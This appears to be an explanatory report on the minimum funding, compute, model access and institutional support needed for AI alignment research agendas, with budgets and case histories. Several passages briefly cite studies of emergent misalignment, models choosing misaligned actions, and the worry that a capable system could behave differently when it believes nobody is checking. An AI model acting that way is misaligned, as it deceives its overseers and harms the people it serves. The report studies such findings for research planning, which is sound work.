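Research on agent foundations was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in 2000 and had about ten technical staff when its research team closed in 2024. *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski about agents that are part of the world they reason about, is the best-known introduction to the agenda's problems.

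MIRI also began a separate line of research in 2017. Its 2024 strategy update quotes Nate Soares, one of its leaders, who wrote in December 2020 that this work had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and supported both lines on a smaller scale. Its leaders still thought individual researchers' ideas worth funding, but none seemed promising enough for the institute to concentrate on.

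By 2024 MIRI's leaders had decided that the world needed to stop developing more powerful AI, and that MIRI should spend its effort persuading governments and the public. MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. In August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been unemployed for a little over a month and had no new funding yet. The discussions that led to the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for jobs and grants had also taken time. A member of MIRI's communications staff told a forum user that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

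MIRI's 2024 decision to close the team followed a change of strategy, so the closure is not a scientific result. Soares's verdict was on the work begun in 2017. A commenter on MIRI's newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would stop sponsoring the research that a pause was meant to allow time for. The closure does show that a theory group's funding can depend as much on its sponsor's beliefs about the world as on the group's own progress. Without experiments to cite, the team would have found it hard to prove that another five years were worth funding.

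Work on the agenda continued without the team. Arb Research lists ten outputs for it in the year to November 2025, with no estimate of staff, and lists further work by Garrabrant and Demski under related agendas. It also quotes Demski recalling that he and his colleagues had drifted apart in their research over a decade, but that their ideas had recently begun to converge. His account is a reason for patience, but it is the impression of someone who has spent ten years on the work. A funder in the ninth year would have had no independent way to tell that convergence was coming.

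Two or three people can sustain such work for a long time. Arb Research estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents covering both humans and AI systems, has three FTEs. It produced six outputs in the same year. CORAL, the group at its centre, dates from 2017. Two people working since then would have used about sixteen researcher-years by 2025, as many as ARC's four people used in half the time.

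### Sparse autoencoders

The individual units inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that tries to separate them. It takes the model's internal activity at some point, a list of numbers **x**, and turns it into a much longer list **f** in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild **x** from **f**. In the basic version,

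**f** = ReLU(W₁**x** + **b**₁) and **x̂** = W₂**f** + **b**₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers adjust the two matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets **b**₁ and **b**₂ to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁.

The left-hand part penalises reconstruction errors. The right-hand part penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If training goes well, each entry of **f** responds to one recognisable concept, such as a city or a tone of voice. Researchers hope to also find entries for deception or hidden goals.

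Sparse coding attracted more people than any of the four agendas above. Arb Research estimates that 50–100 FTEs worked on it in the year to November 2025, which would cost $10–20 million at the illustrative price, excluding computing. It describes the agenda's funders as "everyone, roughly". The 44 outputs include new variants of the technique, a benchmark for comparing them, applications to images and several criticisms. One of the criticisms found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different concepts, which casts doubt on whether the concepts are the model's own.

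In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority after negative results on downstream tasks (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*). Downstream tasks are practical jobs, such as spotting harmful requests, on which researchers can compare SAEs with simpler methods. An SAE feature that looks meaningful to a researcher may still not help with such a task. Neel Nanda and others from the team later argued that researchers should start from a safety problem and use whatever tool works on it, an approach they call pragmatic interpretability.

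DeepMind's researchers moved to other work because the method had disappointed them on the tasks they cared about, but their decision did not end the agenda. Another team with different tasks could reasonably carry on, and some critics thought the method was overpraised but still promising. Anthropic later published work that used a related technique to trace circuits through a model, then released its tools for others to use.

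Researchers came closer to finding good enough evidence to abandon this agenda than any of the other four. That did not require all 50–100 FTEs. DeepMind had about 30 technical safety staff in the September 2025 headcount, and only some of them worked on interpretability. But that team could use techniques the wider field had already developed, so a team of the same size working alone might have taken much longer to test the method fairly.

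### Why some agendas could start small

The agendas that started with a few people and soon had results could build mostly on existing work. Betley and colleagues started from finished models, and the Timaeus researchers started from an existing theory and networks small enough for them to train, so the founders' salaries paid only for the work that hadn't been done. ARC and MIRI could use existing mathematics, but they had nothing to test it on that would have convinced a sceptic. There is no superintelligent agent to check a definition of agency against, and a definition that fits today's language models might not fit a superintelligent agent.

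An agenda also needed fewer people if a single experiment could be convincing. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment showed that a model can give violent advice after training on something unrelated. That result is surprising to anyone who sees it, and another group can check it in weeks, so the researchers didn't need enough people to build a whole theory before they could attract others. If the experiment had shown nothing, they would have lost little time and could have tried something else.

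Quick results can draw many people into an agenda before it is clear whether its method improves on simpler ones, as happened with sparse autoencoders. A newcomer can easily train one, find entries that seem to stand for recognisable concepts, and have something to publish within months, but finding out whether those entries improve on simpler methods takes longer. The agenda's size by 2025 reflected how easy it was to enter as well as how much work the question needed. A small team that compared the method with simple alternatives early on might have saved some of the money, provided it had good enough versions of the method to test.

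Theory groups had to wait much longer for results. ARC had worked for four years by 2025 and was still working toward its test, and Demski spoke of a decade before ideas converged. These groups were small enough that a modest funder could have paid for one, but a one-year grant would have revealed almost nothing about whether the agenda worked. The minimum for them is mostly a matter of time, so paying two to five people for several years may meet it even where paying ten people for one year may not.

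One to five people seem to be enough for a reasonable attempt at a first finding in an experimental agenda that can use existing models. Lines of work that others build on have each involved at least ten FTEs, most of them outside the founding team. These figures are guesses from a handful of cases, all of them agendas that people have heard of.

### The missing failures

Reviews like Arb Research's list agendas that are active and visible. In the 2023 edition, Gavin, the lead compiler, wrote that the only criterion for including an agenda was having heard of it and knowing of at least one person who had recently worked on it. He also wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, so many must have ended, merged or changed their names. Yet the "Graveyard" in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has only two entries, compared with about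 70 live agendas. One is half of the work at FAIR, a Meta AI laboratory, and the other is an effort to build a science of model evaluations.

Comparing successive editions wouldn't recover the rest. The compilers redraw their categories each year, so an agenda can disappear from the list because they merged it with another. Two people who try an idea for nine months and then take other jobs may never have been on the list. MIRI's closure is documented in newsletters, a strategy update and public posts by the researchers because MIRI was old and well known, and it had around ten technical staff.

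This matters a great deal for estimates of minimum scale, because the smallest visible success is a very misleading guide. Suppose a team of two has only a 2% chance of a notable result, and a hundred such teams try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A funder who backed one team of two would fail 98 times in 100. But someone who hears only about the successes would probably find a team of two among them and might conclude that two people are enough.

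The size of a typical successful team can also mislead us about how large an agenda must be if small teams are more common than large ones. Imagine that a hundred teams of two each have a 5% chance of success, and ten teams of eight each have a 40% chance. On average, five small teams and four large ones would succeed, so most successes would come from small teams even though each large team was eight times as likely to succeed. We could discover this only by knowing how many teams of each size had started. No one seems to have published the real numbers for alignment.

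A smaller bias runs the other way. The review counts an agenda's staff after the agenda has become known, when a successful one has usually attracted recruits. The 10–50 FTEs for emergent misalignment and developmental interpretability are therefore well above the size of their founding teams. A successful agenda's founding team is the better starting point for estimating the minimum size, but the funder then has to raise the estimate to allow for teams of that size that failed.

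How much to add depends on how many failed agendas are missing. Funders are best placed to count them because each has a complete list of its own grants, including the ones that led to nothing. A funder could take every grant it made to a new agenda in a given year, such as 2022, and record the number of people, the length of the grant and whether anyone outside the team had built on the work three years later. Even fifty such records would be better evidence about the minimum than the histories of five agendas that became well known.

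## How much compute and model access an agenda needs

An agenda with enough researchers can still be too small if they can't run the experiments it needs. Those experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and researchers measure their use in GPU-hours. A theorist may need no GPU time in a year, while training one modest language model from scratch can take 20,000 GPU-hours.

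Compute costs are usually quoted per hour on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. From 1 October 2026 the cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for one, up from $3.85, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The October update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price as $5.97 an hour for time booked in advance. Long contracts are cheaper, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year rentals at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Nebius's $4.50 is a reasonable middle figure for costing a project.

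### What each kind of agenda runs

Theory needs the least compute, since theorists can often test an idea on a toy network. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines small experiments with a mathematical account of where sparse autoencoders fail. Each toy model took about half an hour to train and evaluate on one gaming graphics card.

Researchers can study how finished models behave by sending queries to a developer's servers, paying by the amount of text. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested whether language models bargain honestly when one side knows more than the other. It used about 4,000 calls per model and spent roughly $2,000 in total on commercial models. The researchers also trained a small model to bargain by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. That took about 3,000 GPU-hours, including discarded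 runs, which would cost $13,500 at H100 prices.

Most fine-tuning is cheaper than that. Researchers commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for recognising unsafe prompts, and its appendix reports that the whole project took 109 hours on rented RTX 4090 gaming cards and cost $88.60. The main experiment's training runs took only 45 of those hours. The rest went to pilots, follow-ups, setup and downloads, so a grant that covered only the planned runs would have paid for less than half the compute time.

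Interpretability research varies widely in cost. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, training one sparse autoencoder on a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. That comes to $35 at the A100 rate in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. But one autoencoder covers only one point in the model, and researchers who want to follow a computation from start to finish need one at every layer.

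In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) built such a set at Google DeepMind for the company's open Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders. Training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (20 million gigabytes) of the models' internal activity to disk. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that would cost around $140,000 on H100s at typical efficiency, not counting storage and engineers.

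Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, costs more still. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, asked whether a model that never reads about dangerous biology is harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The computation for one model was

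C = 8.32 × P × D = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and 8.32 is a constant they measured on their own runs. Each model took 15,632 H100-hours, or about five days on 128 chips, and the compute contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. Filtering the text added less than 1% to the computation, so almost all the money went on training models that differed in what they had read.

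The remaining kind of work takes place inside a frontier developer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained autoencoders on GPT-4's internal activity. The cost of that work hardly matters to an outside funder, because nobody outside the company could have bought the necessary access to GPT-4.

### A year's budget for four people

At an illustrative salary of $200,000 each, a team of four costs $800,000 a year. The table gives one budget for a team that fine-tunes open models and another for a team that also pretrains its own.

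| | Fine-tuning team | Pretraining team |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and overheads | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 1,000 short fine-tuning runs, with pilots and repeats (3,000 GPU-hours) | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| One reinforcement-learning project (3,000 GPU-hours) | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| Queries for four projects | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Ten pretraining runs (200,000 GPU-hours) | – | $900,000 |
| **Total** | **$835,000** | **$1,735,000** |
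| **Compute as a share of the total** | **4%** | **54%** |

The estimate for the short runs is based on *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment in which each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100-class chip. At 75 minutes each, a thousand runs take 1,250 chip-hours. Multiplying this by 2.4, the ratio of total hours to main-experiment hours in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, gives a budget of 3,000 chip-hours. The costs of reinforcement learning and queries come from *Used Car Salesbots?*.

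For pretraining, the budget assumes 20,000 H100-hours per run, the figure reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). That study compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Ten runs would cover two studies of that size and leave two to replace any that fail.

At $4.50 an hour, the $200,000 a year spent on one researcher would buy about 44,400 GPU-hours, enough to run five H100s continuously for the year. Compute therefore costs more than salaries once a team keeps more than five H100s per person busy. For a team of four, this happens during the ninth pretraining run. Ordinary fine-tuning could not plausibly use that much compute.

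The point at which compute costs more than salaries depends on GPU prices. At Nebius's September price of $3.85 per GPU-hour, the ten runs would have cost $770,000, less than the salaries. Amazon's price has risen by about half since March 2025, when an example on the AWS page worked out at $3.93 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand GPUs had sold out, so a team might have had to wait even if it had the money. A one-year contract for 24 H100s at March's price of $2.35 per GPU-hour would have cost $494,000 and provided enough compute for ten runs, but each run would have taken five weeks instead of several days on a big cluster.

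Geodesic Research, the small Cambridge group that ran the *Alignment Pretraining* study, has a budget much like the one in the right-hand column. It said in a funding application on Manifund that it had received about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK's AI Security Institute in twelve months. Its founders had received $335,000 in cash grants over the same period.

Good experimental design can reduce costs much more than switching to a cheaper supplier. Tice and colleagues found that a model given stories about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after the usual post-training. When they added the stories only at the end of pretraining, in an extra billion tokens, the figure was 15.2%. If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, that last stage takes about 36 GPU-hours, or $160. Longer documents would raise the cost somewhat, and someone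 still has to write the stories (a language model did so here), but the saving is several hundredfold. This saving requires a suitable partly trained model to start from.

### What money can't buy

Some questions are hard to study because researchers lack full access to the model. A researcher who can only query a commercial model can count how often it lies, but can't examine the internal activity behind a lie or retrain the model to see what changes. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 required the model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. A larger budget would buy an outsider more queries, but not access to the weights.

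Other questions require access to the training data. To learn whether stories about hostile AI make a model behave worse, researchers have to remove those stories from the data and retrain it. Research on how structure forms during training, like that of Timaeus, requires checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves along the way, because a finished model doesn't show the order in which it learned things.

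Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have removed part of this barrier. Outsiders can fine-tune them, read their internal activity and attack their safeguards without permission. The many follow-ups to emergent misalignment would have been much harder without these models. Lieberum and colleagues released their autoencoders for open models partly because other teams had trained autoencoders on proprietary models that outsiders couldn't build on. However, most open-weight releases don't include the training data or checkpoints.

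Open models also trail the best closed models, usually by six to twelve months according to O'Brien and colleagues in August 2025. This lag hardly matters for studying a fault that language models have had for years, but it matters a great deal when the fault has only just appeared in the most capable systems. Outsiders may then have to wait until an open model shows it too, and by that time the developer may have deployed two more generations.

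If developers won't share their training data and checkpoints, a team can train its own model, but only at a size it can afford. Tice and colleagues controlled all of their models' training data and saved checkpoints during training. Their models often scored about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A group with a few hundred thousand dollars can therefore study what causes a behaviour in a small model. To answer a question about a particular frontier model, a team also needs someone at the developer who will share access or run the experiment, and a larger grant won't remove that need.

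### Free and shared compute

Several organisations now give researchers computing time. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to people doing safety research on open-weight models (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). A grant of that size is more than the fine-tuning team's computing bill for the year, but barely half the cost of one pretraining run.

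Britain has public supercomputers that researchers can share, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. One scheme from UKRI, the national research funder, gives each successful applicant 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. That is plenty for fine-tuning, but too little to train even one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. A larger UKRI call offered 50,000 to 150,000 hours over six months, but no money for staff. The maximum would be enough for seven runs like those of Tice and colleagues. Such schemes suit groups that already have funded staff, working code and a dataset, because a new group could spend most of a three-month allocation getting ready.

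Eligibility rules keep some alignment researchers from using public compute. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* was open only to research groups in universities and public research organisations, which excluded independent non-profits. Its priority areas were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials and defence. Alignment wasn't named, though an applicant might have fitted it under fundamental AI research. But Isambard-AI does host some alignment work, and the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* includes Geodesic's project with the AI Security Institute.

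The biggest offer so far came in October 2026, when Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing time over five years to British safety research, as CNA reported in *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia says most of it will go to the wider research community, with a share for laboratories led by Oxford and University College London and for Imperial College London. All of it is for "agentic safety and security", which concerns AI systems that act on their own. A mathematical theory of agency might qualify but would not need the computing time, and work on how a model represents concepts might not qualify.

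At $4.50 an hour, Nvidia's donation of $50 million a year would buy about 11 million H100-hours. If all 620 people in the September 2025 headcount worked in four-person fine-tuning teams, their computing would cost only about $5.4 million in total. The $50 million is Nvidia's own valuation, and the chips may not be H100s, but a donation of this size clearly matters most for the expensive kinds of experiment.

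Shared compute lowers the minimum budget much more for some agendas than for others. The pretraining team saves more than half its budget. The fine-tuning team saves 4%, which will rarely decide whether it can exist, and theorists save almost nothing. A funder who pays for a shared cluster is in effect subsidising pretraining and large-scale interpretability, and should judge the cluster by whether those agendas deserve the money.

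Published models and tools can be more useful than a cluster that serves only one agenda. Tice and colleagues used a *Deep Ignorance* model as their unfiltered baseline, so they avoided a training run that would now cost about $90,000. They in turn released their models, training data and 11 billion tokens of synthetic text. Anyone with a single GPU can use the Gemma Scope autoencoders, though few outside groups could have paid to train them. Once one team has paid for the expensive training and released the results, the next team needs only the budget for a fine-tuning project. But the next team also has to accept the first team's choices of model, data and method.

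### Do results on small models hold for large ones?

Cheap experiments on small models are less valuable than they look if small models are a poor guide to large ones. In its own application, Geodesic listed two likely ways its work could fail. The early results might not carry over to larger models and more realistic tests, or AI developers might never adopt the method.

Small models can't do some of the things that worry people most. Tice and colleagues wanted to study deception and power-seeking, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't carry out a long plan or use tools well, so they gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions and recorded which one it picked. Adding the good stories cut the misaligned choices from 45% to 9% before later training. That shows a change in the model's answers about what an AI would do. A more capable system might give the same answers but behave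 differently when it has real tools and believes nobody is checking.

Some of the results were unstable even at a single model size. Adding stories about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the stories, and made no difference on the others. After the later training, the same model was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. An effect that reverses between two stages of a small project could also reverse in a developer's much longer training process. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues lacked the budget to repeat their runs with different random starting points.

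There is also evidence that small-scale findings hold in larger models and under more realistic training. Tice and colleagues cite later work that found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions, and research by Ji and others (2025) suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size, which would make their own finding more important for frontier models. For the GPT-4 autoencoders, OpenAI's researchers tuned one of the main training settings on small cases and extrapolated the trend to the large ones, which suggests they considered small models at least somewhat useful as a guide.

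A method that works on small models may still need some adjustment for larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately produced misaligned models at two scales, 7 to 20 billion parameters and 70 billion, but the larger models needed gentler training, usually over more passes through the data. Each smaller model had five runs from different random starting points, but limited compute allowed only one at 70 billion parameters, so the evidence was thinnest at the size closest to real products.

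A clear effect in a small model is a good reason for a funder to pay for a test on a larger one. A failure is weak evidence if the behaviour needs abilities the small model lacks. Tice and colleagues, for instance, found that their good stories didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment, which is a reason to doubt the idea but not enough to abandon it.

Checking a result on a model ten times as large is cheap for fine-tuning and very expensive for pretraining. A fine-tuning run that takes 75 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model would need about ten times the GPU time at 70 billion parameters. That would cost about $56, and five repeats would cost under $300. Researchers still run short of compute because a full study has many such runs. In pretraining, a model ten times as large is usually trained on about ten times as much text, so by the *Deep Ignorance* formula the computation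 rises a hundredfold. One run would cost $9 million and take about 2 million GPU-hours, roughly what UKRI's larger call budgeted for all its projects together.

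## What institutional support an agenda needs

A team with good researchers and enough computing power can still fail if nobody can employ them, manage them or promise them a second year. Meeting these needs usually costs less than a pretraining run. But several of these costs are nearly as high for two people as for ten, so they matter most to small agendas.

### Costs that don't shrink with the team

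An independent team needs a legal entity that can receive grants and sign contracts, with a board responsible for how the money is spent. It also needs payroll, accounts, insurance and annual filings, which take almost as much work for two employees as for ten. Security can also require a lot of setup, even for a small team. Ordinary precautions are enough for fine-tuning public models, but a developer will probably want locked-down machines and strict access rules before it shares unreleased weights with even one outsider.

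Office space grows with the number of staff, but management, mentoring and engineering support grow in steps. One engineer can keep the training code running for several researchers, but a team of two can't easily hire an engineer at one-third time.

The illustrative price of $200,000 per researcher hides these differences. Suppose $160,000 of it pays for the researcher, and that running any independent organisation costs a further $200,000 a year for an operations manager, an accountant and the rest. Each researcher in a team of *n* then costs

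$160,000 + $200,000/n.

A team of five, the median size in the September 2025 headcount, costs $200,000 per researcher. The figure is $360,000 for someone working alone, $260,000 for a team of two, and about $177,000 for a team of twelve. The split between fixed and per-researcher costs is invented, and a new team can put off some of the fixed cost. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn advises groups of two to five to work together for half a year before they set up anything permanent, and says operations hardly matter during such a trial.

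A team also needs committed funding before it can recruit. To offer four researchers two-year contracts, it needs $1.6 million committed at the start, even though it will spend only half of that in the first year. With one year's funding, it can offer only one-year jobs, often to people who could have permanent ones at Google or Meta. Hobbhahn says almost nobody with a family or an established career will risk independent research.

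### Six homes for an agenda

No one seems to have surveyed what each kind of institution costs, so most of the sizes and terms below are rough estimates.

| Home | Typical size | Overhead | Commitment | How it usually fails | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual grant | 1 person | Very low; the researcher does the paperwork | 3–12 months | Isolation, or a gap between grants | Abram Demski, seeking funds after MIRI |
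| University group | A professor and 5–20 others | A percentage of each grant, plus teaching | About 3 years per grant | Students leave, or work drifts towards what journals like | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Nonprofit | About 5 people | Its own administration | 1–3 years | Money runs out, or leaders change plans | Redwood Research |
| Team inside an AI developer | 10–40 people | Paid by the company | Until the next internal budget | The company changes its priorities | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
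| Government programme | Tens of people | Public hiring and purchasing rules | One spending round | Ministers change its purpose | UK AI Security Institute |
| Focused research organisation | 10–30 people | A full organisation for one project | About 5 years, then closure | The technical goal was wrong | LawZero (a partial match) |

An individual grant is the quickest form of support to arrange, but it leaves the researcher without colleagues. One machine-learning engineer who commented in reply to Hobbhahn had once managed a team and spent about $10,000 a week on training runs. After a year and a half of independent alignment research, partly on a small grant, the engineer was sick of working alone and had applied to many alignment groups without success. The engineer then got a good job through the comment.

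Universities already have payroll, buildings and a supply of students, and tenure keeps a group's leader employed when grants run out. But their grants are often small. Myers and Tham (2023) report in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that the median grant at large American research universities is $300,000 over three years. At the illustrative price, a grant of that size pays for half a researcher, so a professor who wants a group of ten has to combine several grants with different end dates.

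A nonprofit can hire whom it likes and change direction quickly, but it can also grow too fast. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that Redwood Research had tried to expand fairly quickly and had recently decided to shrink. He still counted Redwood as mostly a success because, even on the harshest view, it had trained many good researchers, a benefit that a funder looking only at headcount would miss.

Government programmes can pay for more people than most philanthropists can, but their purpose depends on politics. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. The institute still supports alignment work, including the Geodesic experiments.

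A focused research organisation is a time-limited nonprofit that hires scientists and engineers to reach one technical goal, usually a tool or dataset too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. A public library of autoencoders for a large open model would suit this form. Agent foundations research would be a poor fit because nobody can yet specify what the staff should deliver in five years. LawZero is the closest example in alignment because its founders built it around one design, Scientist AI, but it has no announced closing date.

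### Should there be more organisations?

Hobbhahn argued in September 2023 that the field needed many more organisations. He had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and admitted that this made him biased. His main evidence was the quality of the people that Apollo, other employers and training programmes were turning away. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure is for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one is for those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor.

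He thought existing organisations couldn't grow fast enough to hire these people. He argued that the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no alignment work and could later join a surviving group. He proposed that funders offer up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year. A new group wouldn't need its own agenda at first, since it could repeat and extend other people's experiments until its members had ideas of their own.

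The size of the gap is uncertain. Hobbhahn had no firm method for estimating it, and the same strong candidate may apply to Apollo, Anthropic and three fellowships, so someone combining impressions from several hiring rounds can count one person five times. He was better at judging projects than at estimating the gap. He named two lines of work by junior researchers that he would have backed with at least $500,000 for a year. One was the singular learning theory behind Timaeus, which had started on $143,000.

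Ajeya Cotra replied for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where she was then the only person working mainly on technical safety grants. She wanted to fund more work, including some new organisations. But in her experience, seed money for new organisations, especially those with young founders, often caused complications that academic grants did not. She therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's doctorate.

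Other replies concerned the people who would run these organisations. One reader had favoured expanding existing groups until staff at several of them explained how hard it was to coordinate more people. Another wanted new teams to work inside established organisations and answer fully to their leaders, because every extra independent organisation adds a place where dangerous information could leak or a conflict could start. A third had worked on interpretability for four months and wanted to found a laboratory. Friends were willing to join, but incubators and venture capitalists had turned the project down, and the reader was still looking for a co-founder.

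Since then, money has become far less scarce, and programmes such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the Constellation Incubator now help people start AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also looks for founders itself. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff member Luke Muehlhauser describes how grantmakers identify a gap, recruit someone to fill it and help them start quickly. He says there are dozens of such projects to set up. Starting projects this way takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and his team closed an open call for proposals to free up time for it.

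Founders and managers remain scarce. Muehlhauser lists founders as another bottleneck, and adds in a reply that his own organisation can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, still think a lack of organisations partly holds the field back. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that this is partly because the field gives researchers more prestige and better pay than people who build organisations. He adds that the cautious, theoretical people most worried about AI are rarely the type to start companies. He says applications to be a MATS mentor grow by about 50% a year, but the number of people working on AI safety grows by only 25%.

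One critic told Kidd that if the aim was to absorb talent, large employers such as Anthropic could already absorb plenty. The critic also expected most young founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the field that had done so, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety.

The shortage of founders weakens Hobbhahn's claim that little is lost when an organisation fails. The junior staff may well have had no other options, but a person who can both lead research and manage people has many. If they spend two years on an organisation that fails, an existing agenda may have lacked a leader for that time. A funder choosing between a new organisation and a new team within an old one should therefore consider which makes better use of the leader, as well as which employs more researchers.

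### Long grants and slow agendas

Theory groups like those at ARC and MIRI may need years of support before they produce results. A funder with a fixed sum could spread it over a longer period. Myers and Tham studied how researchers would react to this. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities between October 2022 and March 2023, and analysed the answers of 4,175 who did research.

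In one thought experiment, each professor imagined receiving a grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years), then chose from a list of five the two most important changes it would allow. With longer grants, fewer professors chose to work faster. Longer grants also made tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but had no such effect on those without tenure. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the chance of choosing a given option by only one or two percentage points.

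The other experiment offered a choice between a grant of two to five years and one of six to ten. Professors saw the amount of the shorter grant and stated how large the longer one would have to be for them to like both equally. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant to a researcher is

v = αA^γ D^(1−γ),

where A is the amount, D is the number of years, α is a constant for each researcher and γ is the weight on money. Two grants are then equally attractive if

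A₂ = A₁(D₁/D₂)^((1−γ)/γ).

The best fit was γ = 0.77. An average professor with $782,000 to spend over three and a half years would give up about $57,000, or 7%, for one more year. By the same formula, doubling a grant's length is worth 19% of the grant's money. Excluding the tenth of the sample most willing to trade money for time lowers the estimate for an extra year to $34,000.

This may not count against long grants for small nonprofits, because the professors had other sources of income. On average they earned about $157,000, of which only $25,000 depended on raising grants. A researcher at a small nonprofit may owe their whole salary to one grant, so stretching $800,000 from one year to two would cut a team of four to two. A slow agenda therefore needs more money in total as well as a longer grant.

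The finding about tenure is more useful, because most alignment researchers outside universities have no job security and so may behave more like the untenured professors. A five-year grant might not make them bolder if they expect to need publications for a job application in year three. A funder who wants someone to spend five years on a difficult theory could guarantee the salary for all five and promise not to judge them by their number of papers during that time.

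Myers and Tham also used five traits to predict how much each researcher would value time. The fifth of the sample predicted to value it most would give up $71,000 for another year of a grant, while the fifth predicted to value it least would give up $44,000. Researchers valued time more if they were young or cautious, did inexpensive research, or found it hard to raise money elsewhere. Many alignment theorists fit that description. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects how the winners work, so a long, modest grant could help a funder find people suited to slow agendas.

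These results come from hypothetical grants, and only 3.3% of the professors emailed completed the survey, although they differed little from the others in funding and publications. A real example is consistent with these results. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health began offering grants that lasted about 30% longer but paid 10–20% less in total. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared that laboratories would have to lay people off.

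### Sharing the fixed costs

Small teams can avoid much of the fixed cost by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives a project's grants, runs its payroll and keeps its accounts for a fee. The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists several. SparkWell hosts projects temporarily while they test their ideas, and the much more general Players Philanthropy Fund hosts over 600 charitable projects.

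If a sponsor charged a fee of 10% of a team's costs and replaced all $200,000 of fixed administration in the earlier example, two researchers would cost $352,000 a year instead of $520,000. The fee grows with the team, so an independent organisation would be cheaper for thirteen or more researchers. Few sponsors would replace all the administration, however. They can run a payroll, but the team still has to find someone to lead the research and tell people when their work isn't good enough.

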